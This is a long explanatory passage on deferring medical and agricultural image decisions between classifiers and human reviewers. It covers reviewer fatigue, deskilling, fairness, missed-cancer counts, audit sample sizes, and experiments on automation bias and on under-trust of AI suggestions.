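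The usual prevalence effect would have caused more mistakes on the rare class. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people expected a more even mix of classes, grew suspicious after a long run of identical answers, and switched answers when they shouldn't have. This explanation comes from an exploratory analysis, and the participants had no feedback or professional experience. Radiologists know that most mammograms are normal, so they may not react the same way. Still, telling reviewers what mix to expect would take a service little effort.

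### Tired reviewers

A reviewer's accuracy can also change within a day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a workshop study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. Among 1,000 women without cancer, that drop would raise the number of false alarms from 173 to 283.

Most deferral rules ignore such changes. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, built one that takes them into account. They assume that a reviewer warms up over the first few images and then tires. After the warm-up, the reviewer's accuracy on the nth deferred image is

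base + (peak − base) / (1 + e^(k(n − m)))

where peak and base are the highest and lowest accuracy, m is the point halfway down, and k sets how steep the fall is. With one of their example settings and a session of 100 images, accuracy peaks at 100%, then falls to 85% after about 38 readings and to 73% after 60. Images that the classifier handles itself don't tire the reviewer.

The system learns to defer hard images while the reviewer is fresh and to classify some of them itself later, when a tired reviewer would do no better. On four image sets, including slides of colon tissue, it was more accurate than competing methods at every deferral rate. But all the reviewers were simulated. They followed the assumed curves exactly and were as likely to be wrong about an easy image as a hard one.

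Mou and colleagues also give their system the reviewer's recent record, so that it can respond to unexpected changes. For chest X-rays, they simulated a reviewer based on a study of how trainee radiologists tire over a working week. Their system reached an AUC of 0.837, compared with 0.792 for a rule that ignored time. The gain would probably be smaller in a hospital, because they exaggerated the drift in the reviewer's performance to make the methods easier to tell apart.

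One of their tests used real answers from three people, who had each labelled 200 small pictures of animals and vehicles. When Mou and colleagues replayed those answers in order, their system gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points over the rule that ignored time, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. In the matching simulations, most of the benefit came from knowing how a reviewer's accuracy usually changes over a session. Without feedback on the reviewer's mistakes, the system lost at most 0.36 points. That is useful for screening programmes, which may not learn for years whether a reviewer was right.

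Both systems defer fewer images when the reviewer is tired. This may reduce total errors, but more of the remaining errors will be in images that no one has reviewed.

### Does working with AI erode skill?

Months of working with AI may also change how well people do without it. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark suspicious spots on the live video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies that Polish doctors did without AI before and after their centres began using it. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop.

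*Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the study covered 1,443 examinations by 19 doctors, and treats the result as a signal, not proof. The study was not randomized, so the patients or working conditions may also have changed. An expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) also warned against attributing the result to AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. This table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

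| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after AI than before it. But the results don't rule out a modest loss. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp could have been up to 24% lower after AI, while the Polish study estimated a 31% drop in the odds of finding an adenoma. The Norwegian measure also would not detect a decline that affected only smaller growths, and three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

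In both studies the doctors examined every patient themselves, so the results apply only indirectly to deferral. A radiologist who reads only deferred mammograms loses practice in a different way, because she rarely sees a clearly normal one.

### Trading the model's bias for the reviewers'

A classifier that is less certain about one group of people will defer more of their images. Their results then depend more on the reviewers, who may also be worse at judging that group. Suppose the classifier defers 10% of the images from one group and 30% from another, and the reviewers misjudge 5% and 15% of those deferred images. Out of 1,000 images from each group, the reviewers would misjudge 5 from the first and 45 from the second. An error check limited to the images the classifier decided itself might show no difference between the groups.

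This could plausibly happen in eye screening, because cataracts make older people's photographs harder for software to grade, and the human graders who first read the photographs in London also missed more of the severe cases in that age group. Sending more of these photographs to human graders might be an improvement despite that weakness.

The usual tests would not reveal the problem. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that fairness benchmarks for medical imaging compare errors between groups without accounting for deferral, and that benchmarks for human-AI cooperation don't measure fairness. The galaxy experiment suggests that an uneven mix of deferred images can cause errors even when reviewers start without bias. But the experiment used classes of galaxy, so it can't show how often deferral leaves a group of patients worse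 off.

### Cancers in exams that nobody opens

Bernstein and colleagues propose three ways to count missed cancers when AI clears mammograms without human review:

- The gross rate is the share of cleared exams with cancer.
- The net rate leaves out cancers that radiologists would have missed anyway.
- The adjusted net rate also subtracts any extra cancers that radiologists find in the deferred exams because they have fewer exams to read or because cancers are more common among them.

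They applied these measures to the San Francisco exams at two thresholds. The AI was Mirai, an open-source model that estimates a woman's risk of breast cancer over the next year.

| | Threshold of 0.05 | Threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Exams cleared | 41,127 (36%) | 85,220 (75%) |
| Cancers among them (gross) | 49 (0.12%) | 223 (0.26%) |
| Cancers that radiologists had caught (net) | 30 (0.07%) | 141 (0.17%) |
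| Change in missed cancers after the assumed gain (adjusted net) | about 9 fewer | 121 more |
| Women without cancer spared a recall | 2,444 | 5,803 |

The threshold of 0.20 gives the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. That is a common way to choose a threshold, but it suits screening badly because it weights a one-point loss of sensitivity the same as a one-point loss of specificity. The extra 39% of exams cleared at this threshold include about one cancer that radiologists had caught for every 400 exams, compared with about one for every 1,400 in the first 36%.

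Bernstein and colleagues conclude that AI could clear 36% of the exams without adding missed cancers. This assumes that radiologists would find 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in the deferred exams, a figure that Bernstein and colleagues call hypothetical. If radiologists found none of those cancers, the lower threshold would add 30 missed cancers. If they found 10%, AI could clear only about 21% of the exams without adding missed cancers, and if they found 70%, about 53%.

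At the lower threshold, radiologists would have to find 23% of the cancers they previously missed to break even. The change in prevalence alone probably wouldn't achieve this, since the share of exams with cancer would rise only from 0.76% to 1.1%. Reading fewer exams or getting advice from the AI might help, but only an experiment with radiologists could establish how much. At the higher threshold, radiologists couldn't break even, because they would need to find 141 more cancers in the deferred exams and had missed only 66 there.

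The results come from one American centre and count only cancers diagnosed within a year. The comparison also put Mirai at a disadvantage because the radiologists had layered images for some exams, while the model used only flat ones.

### How many images must an audit include?

A service can estimate the error rate of its automatic cases by having people check a random sample. If a fraction p of the cases are wrong, the chance that a sample of n contains no errors is

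(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. For small error rates, this limit is about 3/n. If reviewers check 300 automatic cases and find no errors, they can rule out only error rates above about 1%. In the worked example, a 1% error rate across the 8,000 automatic cases would mean 80 errors a day.

Auditors can combine error-free samples as long as the camera, classifier and threshold stay the same. In the staffing example, with an audit of 400 images a day, the upper limit on the error rate would be 0.75% after one day without errors and 0.15% after five. But if the true error rate were 1%, the auditors should find about four errors a day, so a week without errors might also mean that they weren't looking carefully. When a sample contains errors, the limit rises to about 4.7/n for one error and 6.3/n for two.

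Missed cancers are so rare that small audits provide little information about how often they occur. Suppose a radiologist rechecks 300 of the mammograms that Mirai would clear and would detect any cancer that the original radiologists found, but no others. She would find no cancers 80% of the time at the lower threshold and 61% at the higher one, although the higher threshold misses cancers at more than twice the rate. A programme would need to recheck about 17,400 exams without finding a single cancer to show that its rate of missed cancers was no higher than PRAIM's one in about 5,800 exams.

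Auditors can find more errors per reading if they read mostly images that scored near the threshold. Among the San Francisco exams that the higher threshold would clear, 0.39% of those scoring above 0.05 had cancer, compared with 0.12% of the rest. But the 3/n rule then applies only to the group of images they sampled from, and they still need to check some low-scoring images to catch errors the classifier made with high confidence.

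Another approach uses images with a known answer. Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could test radiologists by slipping such cases into the normal workflow, as their own experiment did. A programme could test its classifier similarly. If the classifier deferred all of 300 known cancers, the 95% upper limit on the share it misses would be 1% of cancers instead of 1% of images. At the San Francisco prevalence, this is less than one missed cancer per 10,000 women. But somebody has already found every known cancer, so the set probably contains too few of the hardest ones.

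Rechecking images can miss errors in a similar way. Of the 223 cancers that Mirai would have cleared at the higher threshold, radiologists had missed 82, or 37%, and a second radiologist might miss many of them too. A programme can count these only by linking its cleared exams to later diagnoses. This linkage covers every woman and takes no reading time, but the results arrive after a year or more, when the missed cancers have had time to grow. The cotton app has no equivalent register, but somebody could count the moths from a sample of traps by hand before the farmer throws them away.

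### Simulated and live review

Many of the gains in earlier sections come from simulations, so they depend on how the simulation represents the reviewer. The cotton test assumed a reviewer who makes no mistakes. Under that assumption, human review in the worked example would appear to remove 400 errors instead of 300 or 160, leaving only 80.

Replaying past readings, as the CoDoC tests and most breast-screening simulations did, is more realistic. It uses the mistakes people actually made on each image, so it accounts for images that are hard for both the classifier and people. But the radiologists made those readings while working through all the images, not just the doubtful ones. If they read only deferred images, a higher share would show cancer, so they might miss fewer cancers and raise more false alarms. The difficult cases could also tire them sooner. The simulated results could therefore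 be better or worse than those in practice.

The live studies of Irish farmers' photographs and of dermatologists' checks on DERM's discharges measured how many classifier mistakes people corrected, but not how many they missed or introduced. None of the live studies described so far compared a service's total error before and after it introduced true deferral.

A service could make much of this comparison itself by recording the answer the classifier would have given for each deferred image, then checking both that answer and the reviewer's against the confirmed outcome. In the worked example, this would show 400 errors for the classifier and either 100 or 240 for the reviewers. The service would have to hide the classifier's answer until the reviewer had decided, because seeing it could change the reviewer's judgement.

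## Do reviewers trust the classifier's flags too much or too little?

Reviewers sometimes trust the classifier's flags too much and sometimes too little. A flag is any information the system shows the reviewer about an image, such as a suggested answer, a score or a notice that it deferred. Reviewers over-trust a flag when they accept a wrong suggestion on an image they would have judged correctly alone, and under-trust it when they reject a correct suggestion.

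In the worked example, the classifier would be wrong on 400 of the 2,000 images it defers. Suppose the service shows reviewers the classifier's answer, and each image has only two possible answers. If reviewers follow a quarter of the 400 wrong suggestions and reject 2% of the 1,600 right ones, they make 100 + 32 = 132 errors, compared with 100 without suggestions.

Not all of the 100 wrong suggestions that reviewers follow count as over-trust, because reviewers would have misjudged some of those images anyway. In this table, 60 of the 100 errors they made unaided are assumed to be on images that the classifier also got wrong.

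| | Images | Errors without suggestions | Errors with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion wrong | 400 | 60 | 100 |
| Suggestion right | 1,600 | 40 | 32 |
| All deferred images | 2,000 | 100 | 132 |

If those 60 errors remain, over-trust accounts for the other 40, or 12% of the 340 images in the first row that reviewers would have judged correctly alone. Under-trust accounts for the 32 errors in the second row. The correct suggestions still reduce the errors in that row by eight, too few to offset the 40 from over-trust.

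Even if reviewers accepted every correct suggestion, following a quarter of the wrong ones would leave them with 100 errors, no fewer than before. Deferral makes this worse because it selects the images the classifier does badly on.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on over-trust, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists thought an AI system was suggesting a category for each mammogram, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

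| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. The inexperienced radiologists were particularly likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which could cause more false alarms in screening.

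These gaps probably overstate over-trust. Diagnostic Imaging points out that nobody read the mammograms without suggestions. If the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% correctly on their own, for instance, the right suggestions would have raised their accuracy by 20 percentage points and the wrong ones would have lowered it by 40. A rating in the wrong category also doesn't always change the woman's care.

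A newer experiment did include unaided readings. Adnan Taib of the University of Nottingham led it, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms, including 14 with a false-negative AI suggestion and 14 with a false-positive one. When the AI missed a cancer, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI, AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports. If these percentages refer to the 14 cancers the AI missed, the typical reader found ten of them alone but only five or six with AI.

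Taib's group also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they fixed their gaze on the cancers less often and for less time when the AI gave a false-negative suggestion. Some readers may have missed a cancer because they stopped searching, rather than because they saw it and deferred to the AI's suggestion. *Automation bias in action* (2026), a conference abstract that seems to describe the same experiment, recommends accounting for these misses when setting the AI's threshold.

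False-positive suggestions can mislead people too. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, or bulges in the arteries, on 20 brain scans, with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group apparently had only three readers, so the lack of change among the very experienced ones may depend on who took part.

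A wrong flag can also change what a doctor does without changing how the doctor describes the image. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* tested trainees in breast imaging with misleading risk estimates. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to fit the wrong estimate. A service that compares only its reviewers' descriptions of images would miss this over-trust.

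All these experiments showed reviewers a far higher share of wrong suggestions than an ordinary screening programme would. In routine use, a radiologist might see hundreds of correct suggestions for every missed cancer. The experiments are more like deferral, where a large share of the suggestions may be wrong.

### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Some radiologists trust AI too little, which a joint statement by five radiology societies, *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, calls algorithmic aversion. *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* mentions a senior radiologist's view that many colleagues had had bad experiences with earlier detection programs and might distrust AI as a result.

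*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence that reviewers trust AI too little. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 patients and estimated the probability of each of two broad findings, such as an abnormally opaque area in the lungs. They saw the AI's own probabilities for only some of the X-rays, and the patient's clinical history for only some. Five experienced chest radiologists had supplied the reference answers.

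The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its scores, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18%, so they did not ignore it. Their average accuracy did not improve, although 48% of them did better with the AI.

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues had 68 of the radiologists each assess the same X-rays with and without AI. One group waited at least two weeks before seeing the same patient again. The other read all their X-rays unaided before reading them with AI.

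The analysis then had three steps. Agarwal and colleagues took the radiologist's unaided probability as a measure of what he or she had seen in the X-ray. Next, they used the reference answers to estimate how strongly the AI's score counted for or against the finding. Finally, they looked for the weights on these two pieces of information that best reproduced the probability the radiologist gave after seeing the AI's score. The result was

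odds after = (odds before)^0.88 × (strength of the AI's evidence)^0.26

Odds are the probability that the finding is present divided by the probability that it is absent. The strength of the evidence is how many times more common the AI's score is among X-rays with the finding than among those without it. Someone who combined independent evidence perfectly would give a weight of 1 to both their own opinion and the AI's evidence. The radiologists gave their own opinion nearly that weight, but gave the AI only about a quarter of it.

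Suppose one X-ray in ten shows a certain finding, and the AI gives an X-ray a score of 47%. That score raises the odds of the finding from 1:9 to about 8:9, a factor of 8. A radiologist who thought the probability was 20% has odds of 1:4. If the AI had picked up only information that the radiologist didn't already have, those odds should rise by the same factor to 8:4, a probability of 67%. With the estimated weights, the radiologist reaches only 34%.

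Giving the AI's score too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI failed to help, because even a small adjustment in the right direction improves the estimate. The radiologists also mistakenly treated the score as independent evidence, although they and the AI look at the same X-ray and often respond to the same shadow. If the AI's score in the example reflected only what the radiologist had already seen, it would add nothing, but the radiologist would still raise the probability from 20% to 34% when it should stay at 20%.

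This second mistake did the most harm when the AI was uncertain. Radiologists became more accurate when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but less accurate when they saw a score in the middle of the range. A confidence threshold defers the images with these middle-range scores.

Agarwal and colleagues tested other versions of their model, in which the weight on the AI was 0.25 or 0.53 and the weight on the radiologist's own opinion was about 1, so the direction of the result is more certain than its size. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. The reference answers are also a limitation, because they are the opinions of five other radiologists. If the AI detected something those five overlooked, the study would count it as an error.

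Only 16% of the radiologists thought the AI was inaccurate, and 13% thought it was unlikely to help in practice, so a low opinion of the AI does not explain why they underweighted it.

### How both findings can be true

A reviewer who gives the AI too little weight on average can still change a correct judgement to a wrong one because of it. Suppose a radiologist acts on any probability above 50%. If the unaided probability is 20% and the finding is present, an AI score with a strength of 8 raises it to 34%, so the radiologist rejects a correct flag. If the unaided probability is 40% and the finding is absent, the same score raises it to 55%, so the radiologist accepts a wrong flag. The radiologist gives the score the same weight in both cases, but starts closer to the 50% threshold in the second.

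The experiments also measured different things. Dratsch and colleagues counted exact matches with a category and looked separately at wrong suggestions. Agarwal and colleagues measured how far radiologists moved their probability estimates, averaged over all the AI's scores. A radiologist who usually makes small adjustments could therefore seem to trust the AI too much in the first experiment and too little in the second.

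A reviewer who accepts a wrong flag may still have reasoned well. If a classifier is right 99 times in 100 and the reviewer is unsure, it is sensible to follow the classifier, even though this will occasionally lead to an error. The case for following it is weaker on deferred images. In the worked example, the classifier is right on 80% of those images and the reviewers on 95%, so a reviewer would need a good reason to accept the classifier's judgment over their own.

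### Telling volunteers that the AI had deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested flags on images that a system had actually deferred. They asked 198 people recruited online whether each of 80 camera-trap photographs contained an animal. Each person saw 20 photographs with the AI's prediction, 20 with a note that the AI had deferred, 20 with both and 20 with neither. Bondi and colleagues chose the photographs so that the AI's prediction was right for exactly half of them.

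The table shows the share of photographs that people judged correctly. The figures in the last column follow from the averages in the paper.

| | No AI prediction | AI prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of deferral | 58.4% | about 56.5% |
| Told that the AI deferred | 61.9% | about 59% |

Telling people about the deferral raised accuracy by an average of 3.0 percentage points, and showing them the prediction lowered it by 2.4. The best message told people about the deferral without showing the prediction. Accuracy was 3.5 points higher with that message than with no message, which would mean 70 fewer errors on 2,000 deferred images if the effect carried over.

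People followed the AI's prediction only occasionally, but it still did harm. Seeing it raised agreement with the AI by 8 percentage points on average, with an increase of 11.6 points when people were unsure of their own answer and 4.5 points when they were confident. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by 5.1 points when the prediction was right, but lowered accuracy by 8.7 points, to 41.9%, when it was wrong.

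Bondi and colleagues explain this by the overlap between human and machine mistakes. Without any message, people agreed with the AI on 69.6% of the photographs it got right, so a correct prediction could fix few answers. They agreed with it on only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so there were more correct answers that a wrong prediction could change.

Whether showing the AI's prediction helps overall therefore depends on how often it is right. Given these two effects, showing it would neither raise nor lower accuracy if the AI were right on 63% of deferred images. The AI was right on 57.7% of all the images the system deferred, so hiding its prediction was better. If it had been right on 80%, as in the worked example, showing the prediction would have helped these volunteers. But they were only slightly better than chance on their own, and wrong predictions could lower a skilled reviewer's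 accuracy much more.

The benefit of mentioning the deferral is harder to reproduce in a working service. The AI had deferred all 80 photographs, but Bondi and colleagues didn't tell people this, so the photographs with a note stood out. They suspect that people took the note to mean a picture was difficult and concentrated harder, but they did not measure how long people spent on each one. In a service where reviewers see only deferred images, a note on every image might soon lose its effect. In screening, reviewers would know about the deferral even without a note, and the higher share of cancers might already have shifted their standards, as *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* warns.

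Two wildlife experts who took the same test also did better when they knew about the deferral, though the four messages affected them somewhat differently. Bondi and colleagues don't expect the exact pattern to hold for other images or other kinds of reviewers.

### Withholding wrong predictions from clinicians

A larger experiment with medical staff found that a deferral message can have a drawback. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 American clinicians written cases of patients hospitalized with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous difficulty in breathing. Each case included a chest X-ray, laboratory results and a medical history. The clinicians decided whether to treat each patient for pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of the three, or none.

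Each clinician judged three cases without AI, then six with it. The AI gave 125 randomly chosen clinicians a score for all three conditions. For the other 134, the system withheld scores that were likely to mislead and showed a message that the model "defers to you", but these clinicians still saw the patient's other scores.

These are the results for the conditions on which the AI was mostly wrong:

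| | No AI | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Showing clinicians the AI's wrong predictions lowered their accuracy by 12 points. Withholding those predictions recovered five points, and the remaining seven-point gap could be due to chance. Unneeded treatments returned to about the same level as without AI, but missed treatments did not. Out of 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians would have missed 42 after a deferral, compared with 31 without AI.

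Jabbour and colleagues suggest that when the AI deferred on a condition, clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the patient didn't have it. The clinicians had all confirmed beforehand that a deferral didn't mean this, but they may not have kept it in mind. The scores still on display could also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. If the screen shows a high score for heart failure and none for pneumonia, heart failure is the easier diagnosis to think of.

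This could explain why the message helped Bondi's volunteers but not these clinicians. The volunteers had one question to answer, and the AI either gave its prediction or didn't. Deferring a whole mammogram is similar. A chest X-ray system that answers for some findings and defers on others is more like the hospital experiment, so its reviewers may need a reminder to check the findings without a score.

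The case against withholding predictions is weaker than it looks from the table. Jabbour and colleagues had chosen diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome in advance, and it was almost the same with withholding as without AI. Clinicians made the right diagnosis 63% of the time without AI, 53% with the wrong predictions and 62% when the system withheld them. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46% with withholding, but the increase was not statistically significant.

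The AI also helped on the conditions where it was mostly right. Treatment accuracy on these rose from 76% without AI to 81% when clinicians saw every score and 83% when the system withheld the misleading ones. If all 135 predictions in the study count equally, overall accuracy was about 73% without AI, 75% with every score shown and 77% with the misleading scores withheld. However, withholding scores shifted some of the errors towards missed treatments.

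A real system would do worse, because Jabbour and colleagues used the known diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. About nine in ten of the withheld predictions were wrong. A system that relied on confidence scores would withhold more correct predictions and still show wrong ones made with high confidence. Jabbour and colleagues used the diagnoses to separate clinicians' reaction to a deferral from the quality of the deferral rule.

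The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness or practice could account for part of the differences from that baseline. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem. The study also used written cases about treating sick patients, whereas most people in screening are healthy.

Unaided judgements make it possible to compare over-trust across these experiments. The last column below shows the net share of correct unaided judgements lost when people saw a wrong suggestion.

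| Who judged what | Correct alone | Correct with a wrong suggestion | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced readers, brain scans | 63% | 23% | 63% |
| Readers in the Nottingham study, mammograms with cancer | 71% | 39% | 45% |
| Moderately experienced readers, brain scans | 60% | 47% | 22% |
| Clinicians, respiratory failure | 62% | 50% | 19% |
| Online volunteers, wildlife | 51% | 42% | 17% |
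| Very experienced readers, brain scans | 63% | 63% | 0% |

The 12% in the worked example is near the low end of this range. At the clinicians' rate, reviewers would lose about 66 of the 340 correct judgements instead of 40.

### Which remedies have researchers tested?

A reviewer who judges the image before seeing the AI's answer has to search the whole image. This should help prevent the kind of miss found in the eye-tracking study, where readers barely looked at a cancer that the AI had not flagged. PRAIM's safety net followed this order, but the study did not compare it with showing the warning at the start.

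Judging an image before seeing the AI's output doesn't teach people how much weight to give the AI. About half of the 68 radiologists in Agarwal's estimates had read every X-ray unaided before they saw the AI's scores, and the estimates for the whole group still showed both mistakes.

In a deferral system, the second look may also bring little benefit. In the worked example, the reviewers' unaided answers would differ from the classifier's on 380 images. The reviewers would be right on 340 of these and the classifier on 40. Looking at all 380 again for 65 seconds each would take almost seven hours. If the reviewers corrected 20 of their 40 mistakes but wrongly switched to the classifier's answer on 20 of the other 340 images, the number of errors would stay the same.

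Hiding the AI's answer from reviewers avoids this. It raised accuracy for Bondi's volunteers and removed most of the extra unneeded treatments in the hospital experiment. Agarwal and colleagues argue from their estimates that, unless radiologists learn to use AI better, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its scores. Sun and colleagues developed a compromise, a rule that shows the AI's opinion only on cases where doing so is predicted to help.

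Reviewers may benefit more from information the classifier doesn't have than from its scores. In Agarwal's experiment, the AI used only the X-ray. Seeing the clinical history brought radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the reference answers, while seeing the AI's scores brought no significant improvement and made each reading take about 4% longer.

Changing the message has worked in one experiment and partly backfired in another, so a service would need to test its own wording. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested displaying the probability of each answer, explaining how the system reasons and making users feel accountable for their decisions. The results of Agarwal's experiment are discouraging for the first and last of these ideas. The radiologists saw probabilities but still misused them, and offering some of them, chosen at random, a $120 bonus for accuracy did not significantly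 change the effect of the AI.

The evidence that explanations help reviewers is weaker. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms alone, with AI, and with AI plus heatmaps of the areas that influenced its suggestions. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's suggestions by one category. The heatmaps helped less experienced readers more than others, but there were only two radiologists at each level of experience. The article also recommends training on common AI mistakes and on cases where radiologists and AI disagree, but the experiment did not test such training.

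Training with feedback would show reviewers when the classifier was right and when they were. None of these experiments compared people with and without such training. Agarwal's radiologists had studied 50 example X-rays with the AI's output, which was evidently not enough. In the hospital experiment, accuracy among the 78 clinicians who had used decision-support tools before fell from 61% to 52%, but returned to 61% when the system withheld its wrong predictions. Among the 181 others, it fell from 64% to 52% and recovered only to 55%. But the experienced users were older and more often physicians, so their experience with such tools may not explain the difference.

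The choice of practice cases probably affects how much reviewers trust the classifier. Dratsch's experiment began with ten correct suggestions meant to build trust, and a training course that shows only the classifier's successes could do the same by accident.

A service could measure each reviewer's over-trust using practice cases with known answers, but each reviewer would need to see many wrong suggestions. If a reviewer follows 3 of 12 wrong suggestions, the true rate could be from about 5% to 57%. If the reviewer follows 25 of 100, the range narrows to 17% to 35%.

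### Reviewers of farm images

These experiments tested medical staff or online volunteers. None tested fruit graders, entomologists or analysts at paying agencies, so the wildlife study is the closest to farming.

In the Irish subsidy checks, department staff knew that the software had marked a parcel red, but they still accepted 76% of the photographs that farmers sent to dispute a finding about crops, so they weren't following the software automatically. Finding out whether they trusted it too little would require visits to a sample of the parcels whose photographs they accepted.

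An expert who reviews cotton-trap photographs could face a version of the mammography problem. If the screen shows nine boxes around suspected bollworms, the expert may check only those nine and miss an unboxed moth, or accept a boxed crumb of soil as a moth. Eight moths are enough to recommend spraying, so an error of one or two could change the advice. A developer could test this cheaply by giving experts the same photographs with and without boxes and comparing their counts with a count of the moths in the traps.
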